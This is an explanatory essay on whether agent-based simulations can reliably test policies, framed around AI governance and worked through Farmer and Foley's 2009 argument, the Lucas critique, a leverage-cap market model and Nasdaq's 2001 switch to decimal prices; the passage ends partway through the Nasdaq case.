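# Testing AI governance proposals in agent-based simulations: what Farmer and Foley's case for agent-based economics implies

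## Farmer and Foley's argument for simulating the economy

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many separate decision-makers, called agents, interact with one another by following rules the modeller has written. The computer works out what happens to the system as a whole. Governments already use such models in epidemic control and traffic planning, and the same method could help them govern artificial intelligence (AI). Before a legislature passes a law for AI developers, such as a fine or a licensing requirement, researchers could simulate a population of developers, users and regulators with and without the law, and compare the outcomes. The law is an intervention, a deliberate change to the rules of the system, and the comparison is a counterfactual test.

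Whether a legislator should believe the result is a question that economists have argued over for some time. Farmer and Foley (2009), in *The economy needs agent-based modelling*, urged governments to test economic policy in this way. J. Doyne Farmer, who had trained in physics, worked at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, and Duncan Foley taught economics at the New School for Social Research in New York. Their article filled two pages of the journal *Nature* on 6 August 2009, in the middle of a global financial crisis. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

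1. Statistical models fitted to past data forecast well while conditions stay roughly the same, and fail when conditions change greatly.
2. Equilibrium models, the main alternative, leave out the banks, derivatives and other parts of the financial system in which the crisis arose.
3. Agent-based models can include varied agents, institutions and the feedback between them.
4. So policymakers can compare policies in an artificial economy before they choose one.

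### Statistical models and the Lucas critique

The statistical models that governments use for forecasting are sets of equations. Economists calibrate them, in the broad sense of the word, by setting the numbers in the equations to match past data. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Macroeconomics from the Bottom Up* recounts an example of this approach's weakness. In 2006, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, used its statistical model to estimate the effect of a 20% fall in house prices. The model projected past relationships forward and gave the answer "not much".

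Farmer and Foley traced the problem to the 1970s. Keynesian models of the time implied that a government could raise employment by accepting more inflation. US policymakers increased the money supply and got both high inflation and high unemployment. Lucas explained why in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), arguing that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so rules fitted to past behaviour may fail under a new policy. Economists now call this the Lucas critique.

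Lucas wrote the standard model of the economy as

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)),

where y is the state of the economy, x is policy, ε is a random shock and θ is a set of numbers describing how people behave. Economists estimated θ from past data, put in a different path for x and read off the result. The procedure works only if θ stays the same when x changes. But θ sums up decisions that people made while they expected the old policy to continue.

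A simplified version of his inflation example, with illustrative numbers, shows the error. Suppose firms produce more than usual only when prices rise faster than they expected, so that output departs from its trend by 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation). Suppose also that firms expect inflation of 2%, its average in recent years. The data will then show a steady relationship, in which the departure from trend equals 0.5 × inflation − 1. An economist who relies on it will calculate that permanent inflation of 6% raises output 2% above trend, but that gain disappears once firms expect 6%.

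Lucas also concluded that good short-term forecasts are no evidence that a model will get a policy change right, which matters for any simulated policy test. In the example, the fitted equation forecasts well for as long as average inflation stays at 2%. But if the authorities announce a new rule and people understand it, Lucas thought an economist has some hope of working out how behaviour will adjust. He wrote that policymakers who want to forecast the response of citizens "must take the latter into their confidence".

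### Equilibrium models before the crisis

Macroeconomists responded by building models in which people look ahead. An equilibrium model usually has a few representative actors, and it solves for a state in which none of them wants to change what they are doing. Central banks mostly use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which follow an economy over time as random shocks hit it. Before the crisis, a typical DSGE model had a single household that stood in for the whole population. This household had rational expectations, meaning its beliefs about the future matched the true odds.

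Farmer and Foley objected to the models' psychology, since real people often act out of overconfidence, fear and peer pressure, but they gave more weight to a mathematical problem. To keep the equations solvable, modellers had stripped away most of the structure of a real economy. The models had no banks, no derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset) and none of the subprime mortgages at the centre of the crisis. Farmer and Foley wrote that the models' predictions on the policy questions of 2009 were "simply non-existent".

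### How an agent-based model produces an outcome

An agent-based model reaches its final state by simulating the agents' interactions, rather than by solving for that state directly. Axtell and Farmer's long survey of the field, *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance* (2025), treats each run as a small theorem: if the agents begin in states S and follow behaviours B, then after N interactions they will be in states S′ = B(S, N). The agents can be households, firms, banks or regulators, and each can be different. Farmer and Foley's example was a consumer who decides whether to save or spend based on the inflation rate, their current optimism and behavioural rules deduced from psychology experiments. This consumer is a rule-based agent, whose choices follow explicit formulas. Some newer simulations use language-model agents, whose choices come from a large language model prompted to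 play a role.

Most of these models also include chance, which the computer generates from a starting number called the seed. A rule-based model with the same seed and the same initial conditions always produces the same run. Modellers therefore run the model with many different seeds to find out how much a result depends on chance.

Interaction between agents can produce emergent behaviour, a pattern in the whole system that is not written into any single agent's rule. The usual example is economist Thomas Schelling's 1960s model of residential segregation. In the version that Axtell and Farmer present, equal numbers of red and blue agents live on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. An agent is content if at least three of its eight neighbours share its colour, and a discontented agent moves to any site where it would be content. Over time these moves produce a highly segregated grid, even though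 no agent prefers one.

Farmer and Foley saw financial crashes the same way. Their main example was a model in which banks' ordinary limits on lending to hedge funds amplify a fall in share prices. They also cited a model by Robert Axtell in which workers move between companies, producing a few giant ones and a vast number of tiny ones, as in real economies.

Farmer and Foley thought that agent-based models could also answer the Lucas critique, because agents can learn and adapt. But agents can adapt only in the ways the modeller has provided for. If a modeller copies a bank's lending rule from the years before a new regulation and leaves it fixed, the simulated bank will go on lending as before, and the Lucas critique still applies. The same is true of a simulated AI company whose fixed rules come from a time without a licensing law.

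The article contains two caveats about the method. Modellers often choose the agents' rules by "common sense and guesswork", which is only sometimes good enough to mimic real behaviour. And a simulation that tries to include every realistic detail soon becomes so complicated that it is "difficult to determine what causes what". Farmer and Foley advised testing each piece of a model against reality and adding complexity only when the problem requires it. They wrote that useful forecasts of the real economy might be possible in principle, but called that goal ambitious.

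Other economists have made the same points more forcefully. Rajiv Sethi welcomed the article in a February 2010 blog post but noted that it gave journal editors and referees little guidance on how to judge whether a simulation's results are robust. *Why Agent-Based Modeling Never Happened in Economics* (2022), a post on Economist Writing Every Day, describes its author's experience of reviewing at least 100 agent-based papers in five years and learning nothing from them. Many described their outputs at length but disclosed almost nothing about the rules and code behind them. The author concedes that journals were probably sending the better papers to someone else, so this is weak evidence about the field as a whole. The post's stronger objection is that a large model contains more choices by the modeller than anyone can test. *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (2014) points out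 that such choices may also reflect the modeller's personal preferences or biases, and that another modeller might not accept them.

### What equilibrium models have added since

Defenders of equilibrium models have responded to the complaint that the models lack banks mainly by adding them. In *On DSGE Models*, Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt (2018) concede that the models gave no warning of the crisis, but add that the overwhelming majority of academics, regulators and practitioners had not seen the danger either. Farmer and Foley cited no agent-based model that had forecast it. Christiano et al. say modellers neglected finance because post-war recessions in the United States and western Europe had not seemed closely tied to financial markets, and the 1987 stock market crash had done little harm to the wider economy. Some equilibrium models included credit problems before 2009, but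 these changed the results only modestly, and modellers concentrated on other things.

In a later model by the economists Gertler and Kiyotaki, a small shock can make a severe crisis possible, although Farmer and Foley had described models of this type as ruling out crises by their very nature. The model includes shadow banks, which have no deposit insurance and buy long-term assets with short-term loans that they must keep renewing. Christiano and colleagues illustrate it with banks that hold assets worth 120 against debts of 100. If every creditor refused to renew at once, the banks would have to sell their assets quickly at low prices, but they could still cover their debts, so a run cannot take hold. If the assets fall in value to 110, however, a forced sale would raise only 95, which is less than the debts. A panic then becomes self-fulfilling, because each creditor refuses to renew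 when the others do.

Some models now also include varied households. Auclert, Rognlie and Straub (2025), in *Fiscal and Monetary Policy with Heterogeneous Agents*, review a decade of work on heterogeneous-agent New Keynesian (HANK) models, in which households differ in income and wealth and face limits on borrowing. Including these differences changes some answers to policy questions. For instance, government deficits raise output much more than in a model with one representative household.

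This work weakens premise 2. Equilibrium models no longer generally leave out banks, and many no longer assume a single household. A narrower version of the premise still holds. In the HANK model that Auclert and colleagues set out, every household still makes the best plan it can and markets still clear. They study small, unexpected shocks to a steady state, after which everyone correctly foresees the path of the economy. Christiano and colleagues describe equilibrium models of financial crises as still in their infancy. They find implausible the models' assumption that people know the odds of an event that strikes a developed economy two or three times a century.

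It is also not yet clear how much the added variety helps in practice. Auclert's *HANK* (2025) proposes these models, with their assumption of rational expectations, as the new core of macroeconomics. But *Estimating HANK for Central Banks*, by Acharya, Chen and colleagues, found that a prominent HANK model forecast real economic activity notably worse than an older model with one representative household. EABCN's *Can Heterogeneous Agent Models Be Useful for Central Bankers?*, the programme for a Bank of England workshop in September 2025, asked how such models can assist central bankers, "if at all".

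Central banks now use agent-based models alongside conventional ones, and Borsos, Carro and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-based modeling at central banks*, judge them effective as complementary tools. Axtell and Farmer also now present the method more as a complement to conventional modelling than as a substitute for it. Because conventional models have improved since 2009, the case for testing policies in a simulation depends more on how well agent-based models themselves perform.

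### From a matching pattern to a policy prediction

In their 2009 article, Farmer and Foley argued that because agent-based models can include realistic agents and feedback, policymakers can use them to compare policies. They left a step in this argument open. Their evidence that the models work was that they reproduce patterns in real data, such as price statistics that "look very much like reality" or the right spread of company sizes. Economists use the term "stylised fact" for a pattern that appears across many data sets and that a model ought to reproduce. In financial markets, the standard examples are that very large price moves are surprisingly frequent and that turbulent days come in clusters.

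Farmer later gave this kind of evidence even more weight. In *Economics needs to treat the economy as a complex system* (2012), he agreed that the Lucas critique is a good reason to derive behaviour from what people want, but objected to making that an absolute requirement. He wrote that when the agents' rules are uncertain, a modeller has to experiment with them and test them by whether the correct large-scale pattern emerges.

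The test is weaker than it looks because different mechanisms can produce the same observed pattern, a problem called equifinality, so the pattern cannot show which mechanism is at work. *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026) lists several market models whose mechanisms have almost nothing in common. In some, traders have rational expectations and the modeller feeds in carefully chosen noise. In others, "zero-intelligence" traders act without any strategy, or traders switch between strategies. All of these models can reproduce the same stylised facts about prices. But an intervention acts on the mechanism. A rule that discouraged traders from switching strategy would change a market whose swings come from switching, but not one whose swings come from outside noise.

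The difficulty also arises within a single model. *The Problem of Calibrating an Agent-Based Model of High-Frequency Trading* (2016) examines a simulated market that reproduces several well-known stylised facts, and shows that quite different parameter values fit about equally well. It concludes that one can hardly accept any insight gained by varying those parameters and observing the model's behaviour. This is a serious problem for simulated policy tests, many of which consist of changing a parameter that represents the policy and observing the result. The finding concerns models of trading within a single day, and the paper exempts much of the work on daily prices. *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model* (2022) describes the same ambiguity and adds that it often comes from how modellers formulate the model, so better calibration software would not remove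 it.

Ordinary practice does little to expose the problem. Validation means checking a model against evidence its builders did not use. According to *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods* (2019), the vast majority of studies seldom go beyond showing that a model can reproduce a set of stylised facts, and modellers often adjust a model's parameters by hand until it reproduces those facts. Facts used to build a model this way cannot also serve as an independent check on it.

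Equilibrium models have a similar problem. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that many DSGE models fit the same economy-wide data but give different answers to policy questions. They propose using data on individual households and firms, which can rule out some of these models. Axtell and Farmer hope such data will do the same for agent-based models, though they say that efforts to fit agents to individual data are only beginning.

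How much validation a model needs depends on its purpose. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) judges a model by whether it represents the world adequately for that purpose, and notes that emergence alone validates nothing. Schelling's grid serves its purpose if it shows that mild preferences can produce strong segregation. A model used to advise on a law has to get the law's effect right, but direct evidence of that effect is scarce because nobody observes what would have happened if the government had chosen differently. In *COVID-Town* (2020), which models an epidemic and an economy together, the alternative policies could be checked only loosely, such as by whether earlier restrictions led to fewer deaths, because there were no real outcomes to compare with the model's numbers.

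### Four questions for a simulated policy test

Four questions help to judge how close a simulation comes to that standard, whether its agents are hedge funds or AI companies.

1. Does the model reproduce patterns that its builders did not fit it to? A model with many adjustable numbers can agree with a stylised fact by accident, or because someone tuned it until it did. One safeguard, which *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* credits to the economists Fagiolo and Roventini, is to name the patterns for the check before calibration begins.

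2. Does the result survive other assumptions? This is the test for guesswork. A modeller can change the seed, the numbers and the agents' rules, and see whether the policy still comes out ahead. Even the order in which agents take their turns can matter, as Axtell and Farmer report of some models.

3. Has the model forecast new data? The data might come from a later period or from another country, so long as they played no part in calibration. Agent-based models face a special obstacle here, because a forecast has to start from the present condition of every simulated household and firm, and complete data on them rarely exist. Axtell and Farmer call this an open problem.

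4. Has it predicted an intervention's effect in advance? Someone has to write the prediction down before the policy takes effect and compare it with what follows. Only this checks the conclusion that Farmer and Foley drew. A good forecasting record cannot take its place, for the reason that Lucas gave: while a policy stays the same, forecasts do not test how people will behave once it changes.

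## Case: borrowing limits in a simulated stock market

Farmer and Foley's main example is a model of investment funds that buy shares with borrowed money. Banks that lend to these funds protect themselves by limiting how much each fund may borrow. Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos (2009) built a small artificial market in *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* to see what happens when this limit applies to many funds at once. Researchers later used the same market to test what would happen under different lending policies.

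### The traders and their rules

The market has a single asset, such as a share, with a fixed supply of N = 1,000 units. The traders all believe a unit is worth V = 1, but its price p moves around that value. They can hold the asset or cash.

Noise traders buy and sell almost at random. The total amount they spend on the asset, ξ, follows the rule

log ξ(t) = ρ log ξ(t−1) + (1 − ρ) log(VN) + σχ(t),

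where χ is a random shock drawn from a normal distribution, σ = 0.035 sets the size of the shocks, and ρ = 0.99 makes spending return only slowly to its usual level, VN. If the noise traders had the market to themselves, the price would wander around V and its changes would follow a nearly normal distribution. Anything more dramatic has to come from the other agents.

The funds are value investors. They buy the asset when its price is below V and otherwise stay in cash. Each fund looks at the mispricing, m = V − p, and at its own wealth, W, and decides what value of the asset to hold:

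- nothing, if m is zero or negative;
- βmW, if m is positive but less than λmax/β;
- λmaxW, if m is λmax/β or more.

The number β measures how aggressively a fund responds to a bargain, and ranges from 5 to 50 across the ten funds in the main simulations. The number λmax is the bank's cap on leverage, the value of a fund's holdings divided by its wealth. Wealth is holdings plus cash, and cash is negative if the fund has borrowed. With a cap of 10, the most aggressive fund reaches its limit when the price falls to 0.8, while a fund with a β of 20 reaches it at 0.5.

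The bank charges no interest and takes the asset as collateral. When a fund's leverage rises above the cap, the bank demands immediate repayment of part of the loan (a margin call), and the fund sells some of the asset to repay it. Fund investors move money into funds whose recent returns beat a benchmark and out of funds that fall short. Each fund starts with wealth of 2 and closes if its wealth drops below 0.2. A new fund replaces it 100 steps later.

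At every step, the computer finds the price at which the traders together want exactly the number of units that exist:

ξ/p + (the sum of the funds' demands) = N.

Supply therefore equals demand throughout, as in many equilibrium models. But the funds follow fixed rules, and no fund looks ahead to the possibility of a crash.

### How a margin call works

Suppose a fund has wealth of 2 and a leverage cap of 10, and the asset is cheap enough that the fund borrows as much as it can. It holds assets worth 20 and owes 18. If the price falls by 5%, its assets are worth 19 and it still owes 18, so its wealth is 1. The cap now limits its assets to 10, so it must sell 9, about 47% of its holdings, and use the money to halve its debt.

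This calculation leaves out the further fall in price that the fund's own sales cause. If the price dropped by another 5%, the remaining assets would be worth 9.5 and the fund's wealth would be 0.5, so it would have to sell another 4.5. In general, a fund at its cap has to sell λmax − 1 worth of the asset for every 1 it loses, which is 9 with a cap of 10, 1 with a cap of 2, and nothing if the fund cannot borrow.

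A fund below its borrowing limit steadies the market because it buys when the price falls. Once it reaches the limit, a falling price forces it to sell, even though its own rule would otherwise favour buying. Its sales lower the price further, which can push other funds over their limits, and their sales lower the price again. The resulting crash is emergent behaviour, and each limit behind it is prudent for the bank that sets it.

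### What borrowing does to prices

Thurner and colleagues compared a simulated market with a leverage cap of 1, which prevented funds from borrowing, to one with a cap of 10. With a cap of 1, price changes stayed close to a normal distribution and were slightly smaller than with noise traders alone. Raising the cap to 10 made both small price changes and very large falls more common.

The large falls roughly followed a power law, in which the probability of a fall bigger than R is proportional to R^(−γ). Thurner and colleagues estimated γ at about 2.5 for a cap of 10, so a fall twice as large was still about a sixth as likely. Under a normal distribution, a fall of six standard deviations is less than a millionth as likely as a fall of three. For American shares γ is typically about 3, which the model matched with a cap of about 7.5.

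Large price changes also came in clusters, and the biggest falls all happened when at least one fund was at its maximum leverage. The noise traders were behaving normally at the time. The funds had borrowed so much that a shock the market would otherwise have absorbed easily caused a crash.

Leverage also builds up in the model during quiet periods, because the most aggressive funds earn the highest returns and attract the most new money. Average leverage rises until a crash wipes many of these funds out. In one set of runs, the researchers capped leverage at 3 for nine funds and varied the cap for the tenth. The tenth fund earned more when its cap was higher than the others'. In a real market, its rivals would feel pressure to borrow more too, and Thurner and colleagues see this as an argument for regulation.

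A sensible-looking regulation could also backfire in the simulation. Banks often lower their leverage limits after prices have been volatile. When all the simulated lenders did so, funds defaulted more often than under a fixed limit, at least for maximum leverage between 7 and 15.

### Basel II and full hedging

In *Leverage-induced systemic risk under Basle II and other credit risk policies*, Poledna, Thurner and colleagues (2013) used the model to compare three policies, extending it so that funds could also bet on a fall in price. For each policy, they tried caps from 1 to 20 and averaged the results over 100 runs. Each run lasted 50,000 steps of five trading days, or about 1,000 years.

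Under the first policy, which Poledna and colleagues call unregulated, the bank sets a fixed cap and does nothing else. The second imitates Basel II, an international framework for bank capital that lets banks use their own estimates of risk. Here the cap depends on how volatile the price has been recently:

cap(t) = the larger of 1 and λmax × min(1, σb/σ(t)),

where σ(t) is recent volatility and σb is a benchmark that the market reaches only in calm times. If λmax is 15 and volatility rises to twice the benchmark, the cap falls to 7.5. A fund with wealth of 2 and assets of 30 would then have to sell half its assets, even if the price were back where it started.

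Under full hedging, a fund that borrows to buy the asset must also buy an option that guarantees it a selling price high enough to repay the loan. For a fund with leverage of 10, that price is 90% of the current one. Such options cost more when volatility is high, and the model limits how much a fund can spend on them, so full hedging also forces funds to borrow less then.

| | Fixed cap only | Basel II | Full hedging |
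|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults when λmax is below about 11 | Most frequent | Less frequent | Less frequent |
| Defaults when λmax is above about 11 | Least frequent | More frequent | More frequent |
| Banks' losses | Largest | Smaller | None, by assumption |
| Who prefers it | Fund investors, with a low cap; fund managers, with a high cap | Nobody | Banks |

When the maximum is low, both regulatory schemes lead funds to borrow less than they would under a fixed cap, and fewer of them fail. When it is high, the changing limit itself becomes dangerous, because a rise in volatility lowers it for every fund at once and all those with too much debt have to sell together. Under a fixed cap, the funds reach their limits at different prices because some are more aggressive than others.

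The funds also grow larger under a fixed cap, managing up to twice as much money. Their trading then keeps the price closer to V, which leaves fewer bargains to buy with borrowed money. At high caps, their average leverage settles at about 1.5, compared with about 2 under Basel II and full hedging. The default rate stops rising once the cap reaches about 8, but it keeps rising under those two schemes.

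These default rates are for the most aggressive of the ten funds, and they are only one measure of success. Banks lost less under Basel II than under a fixed cap at every level of leverage. Since Basel II is a set of rules for banks, a regulator might reasonably give that result more weight than the failure of an aggressive fund. When Poledna and colleagues write that "No one prefers Basle II", they are ranking the policies by what investors, fund managers and banks in the model gain or lose. The model has no wider economy, so the ranking leaves out workers and businesses that a crash might harm. Poledna and colleagues do not recommend any of the three policies, though they argue for making lenders and borrowers disclose their loans and leverage.

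### When each borrowing rule works best

A later model tried to establish the conditions under which a rule like Basel II helps. Aymanns, Caccioli and colleagues (2015), in *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle*, reduced the market to two investors. One is a bank that borrows up to a target, and it represents every investor who behaves this way. The other is a fund that never borrows and tends to buy when the price is low. The bank sets its target by the formula

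target leverage = α(σ² + σ0²)^b,

where σ is the bank's estimate of volatility, α is its appetite for risk and σ0 is a small constant. The policy is the number b. At −0.5 the bank cuts its leverage when volatility rises, as under Basel II. At 0 it keeps its leverage constant, and above 0 it borrows more when volatility rises.

Aymanns and colleagues adjusted the model so that average leverage was 5.8 under every policy, and then looked for the value of b that made the bank's worst losses smallest. The answer depended mainly on the size of the banking sector:

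- When the bank was tiny compared with the fund and the outside shocks were strongly clustered, the Basel II value of −0.5 was best.
- When the bank was a tenth of the fund's size and the shocks were less clustered, the best value was about −0.2.
- When the bank grew to 27% of the fund's size, the best value was close to 0.

Caccioli (2025), in *Understanding Financial Contagion*, explains that a small bank can safely treat volatility as external because its trades hardly move the market. A large bank creates volatility when it sells, then sells more in response. If the bank keeps its leverage constant, it still has to sell when prices fall, but it avoids the extra sales caused by a falling leverage target. The most effective measure in the model was to let the bank move towards its target more slowly, which amounts to giving borrowers more time to repay.

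When a large bank follows the Basel II rule, the model produces a repeating cycle of 10 to 15 years. After a crash, volatility is high and the bank borrows little. The bank estimates risk from past prices, with a memory of about two years, so its estimate falls as time passes after the crash. It then borrows and buys more, and the price rises smoothly, which lowers its risk estimate further. Eventually leverage is so high that a small rise in estimated risk forces a large sale. The cycle continues even when Aymanns and colleagues remove all outside shocks.

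They note that this resembles the long calm before 2008 and the crisis that followed, and suggest that the housing collapse may have only triggered the crisis. They call the resemblance "suggestive" but do not claim to have shown that Basel II caused the crisis. They also warn about risk management more broadly: "The cure can be worse than the disease."

### The four questions applied

The models reproduce patterns their builders did not put in directly. The noise traders' shocks in the original model follow a normal distribution, so the very large falls must come from the way the funds trade. Poledna and colleagues also compared their simulated volatility with the VIX, an index of the volatility investors expect in US shares. In both, volatility rises sharply and then fades gradually, a shape that a standard statistical model did not reproduce. The match was only partial because, unlike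 the real market, the simulated one had long periods of almost no volatility.

Axtell and Farmer list understanding clustered volatility among the achievements of agent-based modelling in finance. Cristelli, Pietronero and Zaccaria (2011), in *Critical Overview of Agent-Based Models for Economics*, are more cautious. They count about 15 free parameters in the model by Thurner and colleagues, although its assumptions about behaviour are few and simple. They also point out that volatility in the model clusters even when funds cannot borrow, and that this weaker clustering is closer to what real markets show. Leverage may therefore explain the model's large falls better than it explains the clusters.

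Different mechanisms can also produce the same market patterns, a problem called equifinality. In a model that Cristelli and colleagues built, large price moves and clustered volatility arise because traders follow trends and copy one another. None of these traders borrow, so a leverage cap would have no effect.

The ten-year cycle is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Aymanns and colleagues chose the bank's size and appetite for risk partly to produce a cycle of about that length. They took the bank's two-year memory from industry practice. With these settings, the bank's leverage was about 6, while the typical real figure was about 20. They acknowledge that being unable to match both the cycle length and real leverage is a clear weakness.

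The policy results varied little across the 100 runs, but it is less certain that they would hold if the agents followed different rules. Thurner and colleagues call the funds' demand rule "fairly arbitrary" and describe an alternative in which funds never sell into a falling market, and a failed fund hands its shares to the bank, which keeps them. In that version, both the feedback and the danger to the system disappear.

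Poledna and colleagues describe their results as relatively insensitive to assumptions, but say that a complete check is not feasible because the model has so many parameters, several of which depend on one another. Their policy comparison also assumes that all the funds agree on what the asset is worth. When they gave each fund its own estimate, the funds' actions became less synchronized, which weakened the mechanism that had made the regulations harmful.

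The Lucas critique applies here too. A simulated fund borrows the maximum allowed under every policy. If a real fund knew its limit might suddenly halve, it could choose to borrow less, which would reduce the forced sales that make Basel II perform poorly in the simulation.

Farmer (2025), in *Quantitative agent-based models*, recalls a similar objection to the leverage-cycle model. An economist from the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee behind the Basel rules, pointed out that the cycle would vanish if the bank had rational expectations. Farmer agreed, but asked whether anyone really thought typical investors had understood what was coming before 2008. His reply is a good defence of the model as an account of one crisis, but it is less convincing for a simulated bank that goes through a crash every decade or so and never changes its method.

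None of the three studies forecast new data. Thurner and colleagues made what they call a "falsifiable prediction", that extreme price moves and clustered volatility should rise and fall with leverage, but they left the test to others. Farmer describes the leverage-cycle model as a "very simple, stylized toy model" and contrasts it with models that aim to predict numbers for a particular economy. Caccioli, however, describes a related model that used the 2007 balance sheets of US commercial banks and had some success in identifying which banks failed between 2008 and 2011.

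None of the studies predicted the effect of an intervention before it happened. Basel II already existed and full hedging was hypothetical, so there was no later event to compare with the results, unlike with a simulation of Nasdaq's switch to decimal prices. Regulators have good reason, based on these models, to ask how many borrowers a rule would force to sell at the same time. But they cannot use the models to determine whether a real market is above or below the point at which the rule starts to do harm, because the figure of 11 depends on the parameters of an invented market.

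## Case: Nasdaq's switch to decimal prices

US stock markets used to quote prices in fractions of a dollar. Nasdaq's tick size, the smallest step between two quoted prices, was an eighth of a dollar until 1997 and then a sixteenth, or 6.25 cents. In 2001 Nasdaq cut it to one cent. A team of modellers had already simulated the change and predicted its effects.

Much of the trading on Nasdaq went through dealers called market makers. A market maker quotes a bid, the price at which it will buy a share, and a higher ask, the price at which it will sell. The gap between the best bid and the best ask is the spread. If the bid is $20 and the ask is $20.0625, a customer who buys 1,000 shares and sells them straight back loses $62.50. With a one-cent spread, the customer loses $10.

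Smaller ticks let market makers compete by offering slightly better prices, but also make it cheaper to jump ahead of someone else's order. *Securities Markets* (2005), a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the example of an investor who bids $10.00 for 15,000 shares. Another trader sees the order, bids $10.01 for 100 shares, and buys from the next seller ahead of the investor. If the price then looks likely to fall, the trader can sell those shares to the investor at $10.00 and lose only a cent on each. Under the old tick size, the trader would have risked at least 6.25 cents a share.

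### How the model worked

In 1998, Nasdaq turned to BiosGroup, a Santa Fe consultancy. According to Rothfeder's *Case Study*, Nasdaq's president, Alfred Berkeley, was worried about the steep rise in share prices and wanted a way to stop the bubble growing. The project never gave him one, but he valued what it taught him about how markets respond to new rules, and said that it "had predictive power".

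The model contains a single stock. Its underlying value follows a random path that the modellers set, and investors receive a noisy estimate of it. Some investors compare this estimate with the market price, while others follow price trends. Market makers can also learn from the flow of orders, so they usually know more than investors. The model also includes Nasdaq's order-handling rules and the electronic networks that match buyers and sellers without a dealer.

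*An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market*, by team member Outkin, describes how the team gave the simulated market makers their strategies. Nasdaq supplied its audit trail, which identifies the market maker behind each trade. The team first adjusted the model until its prices, volumes and trade sizes were distributed similarly to the real ones. They then used the audit trail to infer how individual market makers set their quotes. For some fairly simple strategies, the simulated behaviour matched the real behaviour with a precision of 60–70%.

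Other simulated market makers learned by trial and error which quotes made money. When an agent went bankrupt, a process modelled on evolution determined what type of strategy its replacement would use. Letting strategies change in these ways partly answered the Lucas critique, because a smaller tick might reward strategies that no real dealer had yet tried and that were therefore missing from past data.

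The team also programmed "parasitic" traders, who undercut the best quote by one tick and add little to the supply of shares on offer. *Nasdaq Modeling and Complex Systems Prediction* (Outkin, 2019) reports how far the simulated price strayed from the stock's true value as the tick size fell. A smaller tick interfered more with price discovery when there were more parasitic traders. Price discovery is the process by which trading brings a price into line with what an asset is worth.

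The model also reproduced the excess of very large price changes seen in real markets, even though changes in the stock's true value followed a normal distribution and no trader was programmed to copy the others.

### Six predictions and what happened

Nasdaq switched to decimal prices in three stages, converting 14 stocks on 12 March 2001, about 200 more securities on 26 March and the rest on 9 April, according to Mondo Visione's *Nasdaq To Complete Decimalization On Monday* (2001). In June it sent a report on the effects to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator; PLANSPONSOR's *NASDAQ Reports Smooth Sailing with Decimal Switch* (2001) summarises it. The modellers relied largely on Nasdaq's own research to judge their predictions. GAO did a separate study using trading data from 2000 to 2004 and interviews with almost 70 market participants.

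| Prediction | Modellers' verdict | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Price discovery will get worse | Supported by strong but indirect evidence | GAO found fewer shares on display, but steadier prices |
| The effect on investors' wealth may be unclear | Supported, because some types of investor did not benefit | GAO found lower trading costs for both small and large investors |
| Market makers' strategies will shift abruptly | Unambiguously supported | GAO found that market makers changed their business practices, but did not test for abrupt shifts |
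| Spreads may cluster more at certain values | Supported, because Nasdaq found clustering in quotes | GAO found that clustering in quotes weakened between 2001 and 2004 |
| Parasitic strategies may become more effective | Supported, because more traders stepped ahead of customers' orders | Traders and an SEC official told GAO the same |
| Volume will rise, by perhaps 15% to 600% | Missing from Outkin's list of successes | PLANSPONSOR reports a rise of 1% |

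In his 2019 slides, Outkin says that five of the six predicted outcomes occurred, but he doesn't name the exception. It was almost certainly volume, the only numerical prediction. Its range was very wide, since a 600% rise would mean seven times as much trading. Nasdaq's figure compares the two weeks before 9 April with the two weeks after, so volume may have risen later, but by then other causes would also have affected it.

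The prediction about price discovery is hard to check. The modellers could compare the simulated price with the stock's true value because they had set that value themselves, but nobody knows the true value of a real share. GAO found that the typical hourly variation in Nasdaq prices fell from 0.97% to 0.75%. Nasdaq's own study found that the average number of shares on offer at the best prices fell by about two-thirds. Gibson, Singh and Yerramilli (2003) cite research that also found fewer orders waiting to trade, but no sign that this had made trade execution worse by the usual measures.

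The prediction about investors' wealth could hardly fail, because almost any mix of gains and losses would count as unclear. It also included no estimate of how much trading costs would fall. GAO calculated that the effective spread on Nasdaq, a measure based on the prices customers actually paid, fell by 59%. Costs for large investors fell by 30% to 53%, although GAO warned that a long decline in share prices had probably contributed.

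The modellers had already seen dealers' strategies change abruptly in data from 1997, when Nasdaq cut its tick from an eighth to a sixteenth of a dollar, so their third prediction was partly an extrapolation from that case. There is little independent evidence on it. PLANSPONSOR's *Decimalization Impacts Trading Strategies* reports a survey in which more than three-quarters of traders said they had changed their strategies, but this does not establish that market makers did so abruptly.

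In the 1990s, spreads on Nasdaq clustered, meaning that some occurred far more often than others, and this led to accusations that dealers were colluding. In the simulation, spreads clustered without any collusion, which is a useful result whatever happened in 2001. The modellers predicted that the clustering of spreads would increase, but the evidence they cite concerns the clustering of quotes.

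The prediction about parasitic trading has the best independent support, but it did not require a simulation. GAO notes that the finance researcher Lawrence Harris predicted in 1997 that smaller ticks would make stepping ahead more common and lead investors to display fewer shares.

### A more precise forecast

None of the six predictions gave a figure for the spread, although reducing it was one of the SEC's main aims. Loistl, Schossmann and Veverka (2004) gave one in *Tick size and spreads*, using KapSyn, a different simulation of Nasdaq. They first tested their method on the 1997 change. For stocks priced above $10, it produced a 13.67% fall in the average spread, compared with the falls of 10.94% and 14.72% that two studies had found in the real market.

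Loistl and colleagues then applied the method to decimal prices and forecast an average fall of 7.91%, with results for individual stocks ranging from a rise of 2.82% to a fall of 15.51%. The paper appeared after the switch, but they wrote that no results were available yet. They called their figures "a reliable forecast of the real effects". According to Nasdaq's report to the SEC, the actual fall was 50.8%, from 7.8 cents to 3.8 cents.

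Part of the error came from how they summarised the simulation. They simulated four stocks with seven different tick sizes, fitted a straight line,

spread = k × tick size + d,

and used the line to calculate the effect of the new tick. For the stock Juniper in a falling market, the simulated spread dropped from about 33 cents to 3 cents when the tick went from a sixteenth of a dollar to a cent, a fall of about 91%. The fitted line turned this into a fall of 7%.

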